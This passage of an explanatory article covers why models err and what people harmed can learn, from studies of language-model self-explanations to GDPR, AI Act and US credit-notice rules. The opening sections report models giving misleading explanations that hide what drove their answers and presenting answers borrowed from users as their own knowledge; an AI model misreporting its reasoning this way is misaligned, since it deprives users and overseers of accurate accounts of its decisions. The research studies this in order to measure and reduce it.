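In 5% to 15% of cases the explanation was highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A reader relying on the explanation would have missed that the victims' sex affected the decision. In the income data, however, changing education made misleading explanations more common, but changing sex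 or race did not.

An explanation might help merely because it is plausible. To check this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanation seems to contain some information about that model that another model's explanation lacks, but explanations from a different model with access to only the question and the answer provided around nine tenths of the benefit.

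### Training models to report what changed their answer

Explanations could be more useful if developers trained models to give accurate ones. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Did the Model Use That?* for information included with a question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably X. They call the remark influential if the model answers X when the remark is included but at most once in four runs without it. If the model still answers X at least three times in four without the remark, the remark was not influential. They exclude the cases in between.

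Eleven leading models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggestion had changed their answer. They scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reports score 1. Most of the models rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini attributed its answer to the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where the suggestion had changed it, but also in 65% of the cases where it had not.

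The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and corrects only the last line, which states what the answer relied on. The corrections come from running the model again without the suggestion, so the method needs no human labels.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Influential suggestions not reported | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |
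| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 6% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 19% | 12% |

The last two columns show scores after training. These scores are less impressive than they look, because attributing the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89. The harder test includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, so this rule is useless there. The three models that Zhou and colleagues report on scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on that test.

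The models also learned a fairly narrow skill. One trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search tools, and even training on four kinds of information hardly helped models report the influence of notes in the system prompt. Of 50 responses examined that had unreported influences, 32 presented the borrowed answer as the model's own knowledge.

For a single disputed answer, running the model again without the suspected item is better than asking the model what influenced it. This test takes only a few runs, and CREDIT was trained on results from the same test, so its reports can at best be as accurate. When a prompt contains dozens of documents, a trained report takes less computation than rerunning because the model produces it along with the answer. However, if two documents both support the wrong answer, removing either one alone may change nothing,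 and rerunning would wrongly suggest that neither had any influence.

### Why the model cannot report on its training data

All these tests change the prompt. They work because the prompt is short and known, so an investigator can remove any part of it and see how the answer changes. But the training text changed the model's weights months before the prompt was written, and the model contains no record of which document changed which weight. A model may repeat passages from its training text, but this doesn't show which passages led to an answer.

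A model asked why it answered 2023 might write that its training data end in that year. It could have learned this statement from general text about language models, and it might write the same thing even if its data ended later. Changing the prompt could not test whether the statement is true. Van Adrichem and colleagues had to count the years in the data and fine-tune the model again.

In Zhou and colleagues' terms, a perfect report on that question would state that the answer relied on nothing, because the user supplied no information. This would mean only that the cause lies in the model's weights, which is where skewed training data would have their effect. A user could easily misread it to mean that the answer was unbiased.

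A self-explanation can still provide a lead. If it mentions a person's age, and changing the age changes the answer, developers know what to look for in the training text. But even a faithful explanation may not show whether biased data caused the error. Suppose the X-ray model could explain its outputs, and its explanation for patient A was that the image had no hospital tag. This would be faithful, since adding a tag would change the output. The same explanation would be just as faithful for patient B, even though that error would remain after retraining on unbiased data.

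## What can a person harmed by a wrong output find out?

Most methods for diagnosing a model's error need resources that patient A does not have. A has one result and, later, perhaps a correct diagnosis. The hospital can run the model on other images. The developers have the weights, the training images and the computers to retrain the model. These resources limit what each of them can learn about A's error.

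### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an investigator can do | Result for patients A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Compare it with a later diagnosis | Both outputs were wrong |
| Repeated queries | Paste a tag onto the X-ray | Both outputs change to "diseased" |
| Weights | Calculate exact scores for the tag and the sign | The missing tag is the largest push towards "healthy" for both |
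| Training data | Count the tags by diagnosis | 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy images have a tag |
| Means to retrain | Paint over the tags and train again | A's output changes, B's does not |

A person may not be able to tell from a single output that it was wrong. A missed illness will probably become apparent in time, but when a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

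Someone who can query the model freely, such as a user of a closed language model, can test a suspicion by editing the input and seeing whether the output changes. They can also measure error rates if they have enough cases with known answers.

An investigator who has the weights can compute gradients and concept directions, but for patient A these add little to what a pasted tag already shows. The investigator can see the skew itself only in the training data. Counting tags there doesn't show that the model relied on them, so the investigator also needs to query the model, and still has to retrain it to tell A's error from B's.

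Someone who has the training images but not the model can train a substitute. The substitute shows what kind of model those images tend to produce, but the hospital's model may differ by chance.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A person may get little of this access even with court orders in their favour, as a dispute in Austria shows. The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency is now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

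CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 a federal court found this information insufficient. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, then refused, saying that the agency had told CK enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the decision.

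The statement about equal weighting was a poor explanation even if it was true. Patient A could learn from it that the X-ray model gives the tag and the sign fairly similar weights and still not know that the missing tag had determined the result.

CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

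With the formula and her own values, CK would have had something like access to the weights, and the list of scores would have served as a set of past queries. The list did not include any data from which the agency might have derived the formula.

The Vienna court saw clear indications that the agency's information in CK's case was untrue, because the score she had received showed very good credit standing while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. But the proceedings were about her right to information, so they did not settle whether the rating was wrong, which factor had lowered it, or how often the agency's scores were wrong. The judgment also does not establish that the formula was learned from data, and experts may have written it by hand. Because the operator refused the contract, nobody could observe whether CK would have paid.

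### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much CK was entitled to know under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers had long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that it did. A company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the specific result. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

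They also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This is sensible for most readers, but a short explanation in plain language is harder to check, and the expert had wanted the formula so that CK could check the agency's account. CK's case shows why checking matters. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Officials who can see more than the person concerned may therefore do some of the checking.

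The ruling may not help a person discover skewed training data. The Vienna court asked, among other things, whether a person must be told the origin of the parameters, which for a trained model would include the training data. But the answer concerns how a company uses the data of the person who complains. A lawyer could argue that the "principles" behind a learned score include how it was learned, but the ruling does not settle this.

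The right is better suited to finding errors in a person's own data. One of its purposes is to let people check that these data are correct, so someone might discover that an agency had confused them with a debtor of the same name. The right mainly covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor looks at patient A's X-ray and makes the final decision, A may have no right to this explanation.

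### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right that does cover decisions people make with the help of a model. It applies to the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except those in the annex's second category, critical infrastructure. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

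*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

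An explanation may not reveal that biased data caused an error, because the duty to explain falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. A bank that bought its scoring model may never have seen the training data, so it could answer honestly and completely without mentioning them. Patient A would probably not have this right, because it applies to high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III, and diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

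It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but did not change Article 86 or its start date. For Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The right therefore formally exists, but until then a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk.

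Under the amended rules, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rules would let a bank keep using an unchanged scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

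### Rules about the data themselves

The AI Act's data-quality duties are more likely to reveal a skew in the training data than any of its rights to an explanation. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and to look for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. Developers who did this carefully might have noticed that nearly all the tagged X-rays came from diseased patients, and patient A might then have received a correct result.

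But they would owe the evidence to authorities, not to A. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets national authorities and official testing bodies assess the system. This must include where the training data came from and how the developers selected and labelled them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85 (reprinted in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*) to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. Bodies that enforce equality law can ask the same authority for documentation, and the European Union's amendments require the authority to respond without undue delay. The 2024 text also lets market surveillance authorities demand the training data. A would have to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

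Articles 10 and 11 do not apply yet either. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other Annex I products.

Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently usually requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. Since July 2026, an amendment, Article 4a, has let developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias when there is no other effective way to do so. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These are reasonable protections for privacy, but if a person complains two years after the developers deleted the data, an outside expert may be unable to repeat the check.

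### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones, whether or not they use a computer. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. Lenders typically choose up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits, from a standard list.

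This duty would have worked fairly well for the hospital tag. The hospital would have to tell patient A that the principal reason for the output "healthy" was "no hospital tag". Most patients would find that odd and ask about it. Unlike a heat map, a notice can easily list something that is missing. But patient B's notice would also list the missing tag first, so B would probably blame it too.

The reasons are also less certain for complex models. Attribution methods often disagree, so two lenders using the same model could, in good faith, give the same applicant different principal reasons.

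French law requires public bodies that use algorithms to tell a citizen, on request, which data they processed, where the data came from, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights they applied to that person's case. A citizen could use this information to check a calculation, but the weights alone would not show what data had produced them.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies in December 2026? | Would it reveal the skewed X-ray collection? |
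|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Yes | No, though it might name the tag |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Unclear until December 2027 | No, though it might name the tag |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | Authorities | No | Possibly |
| US Regulation B | The credit applicant | Yes | No, though it might name the tag |

The last column assumes that each duty covered the X-ray model, which most of them would not.

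### Telling people about the training data

Developers could also voluntarily describe their training data to the people affected. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, a document that records why and how the dataset was created, what it contains, and what it is suitable for. They wrote mainly for developers, but Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, turned the idea into a set of questions and answers for ordinary users about how the data were collected, whom they represent, what they are suitable for, and what problems they have.

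Twenty-seven people, 9 of whom had experience of machine learning, each saw these explanations for four imaginary systems. The explanations revealed obvious faults, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, in the data for a system that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions. The data for the other two, a university admissions system and a speech recognition system, looked fairly balanced.

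| Median rating | Balanced data | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant. People without technical training understood the explanations about as well as the experts did, although four of the nine experts had expected the explanations to be more useful to people who knew machine learning. One participant said that a rejected Indian student who learned that only 1% of the training data came from Indians could suspect that the model had not learned enough about people like them.

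That would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't be a finding about the student's own application. Six of the 27 participants thought the explanations were not enough to judge fairness, and three of those six, all experts, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions. Five others trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and it measured opinions about invented systems, so it doesn't show that anyone harmed by a real system would find the cause.

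A description of the X-ray collection could easily make it look unbiased. Half the patients are diseased, half the images have a tag and half show the disease sign, so three separate bar charts would each show an even split, and Anik and Bunt's participants might well have rated the data as fair. The skew appears only when someone counts tags and diagnoses together, or when the datasheet records that most of the diseased patients came from one hospital. A written account of how the images were collected might therefore help patient A more than many charts.

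### Models that people can read

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in 2019, have argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't know whether theirs is one of them. Rudin also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate, especially for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

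A readable model would have made CK's dispute much simpler. The Court of Justice wanted CK to get an explanation she could understand, and the expert wanted her to get one she could check. A short list of points for age, address and payment history could have met both requirements, and CK could have added up the points herself.

The argument is weaker for images, because the individual pixels of an X-ray have no meaning that a patient could check. Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead, but someone still has to choose them.

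The main objection is that a readable model learns from the same data. The X-ray model in the example is already about as readable as a model can be, since it just adds two scores, but publishing those scores would not correct any of its errors. It would help in another way. The tag's score of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, so a statistician could work out that tags were 19 times as common among the diseased patients in the training data as among the healthy ones, but not whether the tag was spurious. Even this much is possible only because the model is so simple. With many overlapping features, nobody could work out the proportions from the scores.

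When the fault is in the labels, a person may not find it even if they can read the model. The scorecard for released prisoners, for example, does not use race, but it adds points for earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, those people get more points, and the records of new arrests used to test the scorecard will have the same bias. Likewise, a Black patient could confirm that a hospital had correctly applied a simple formula for predicting costs without learning that costs were a biased stand-in for illness.
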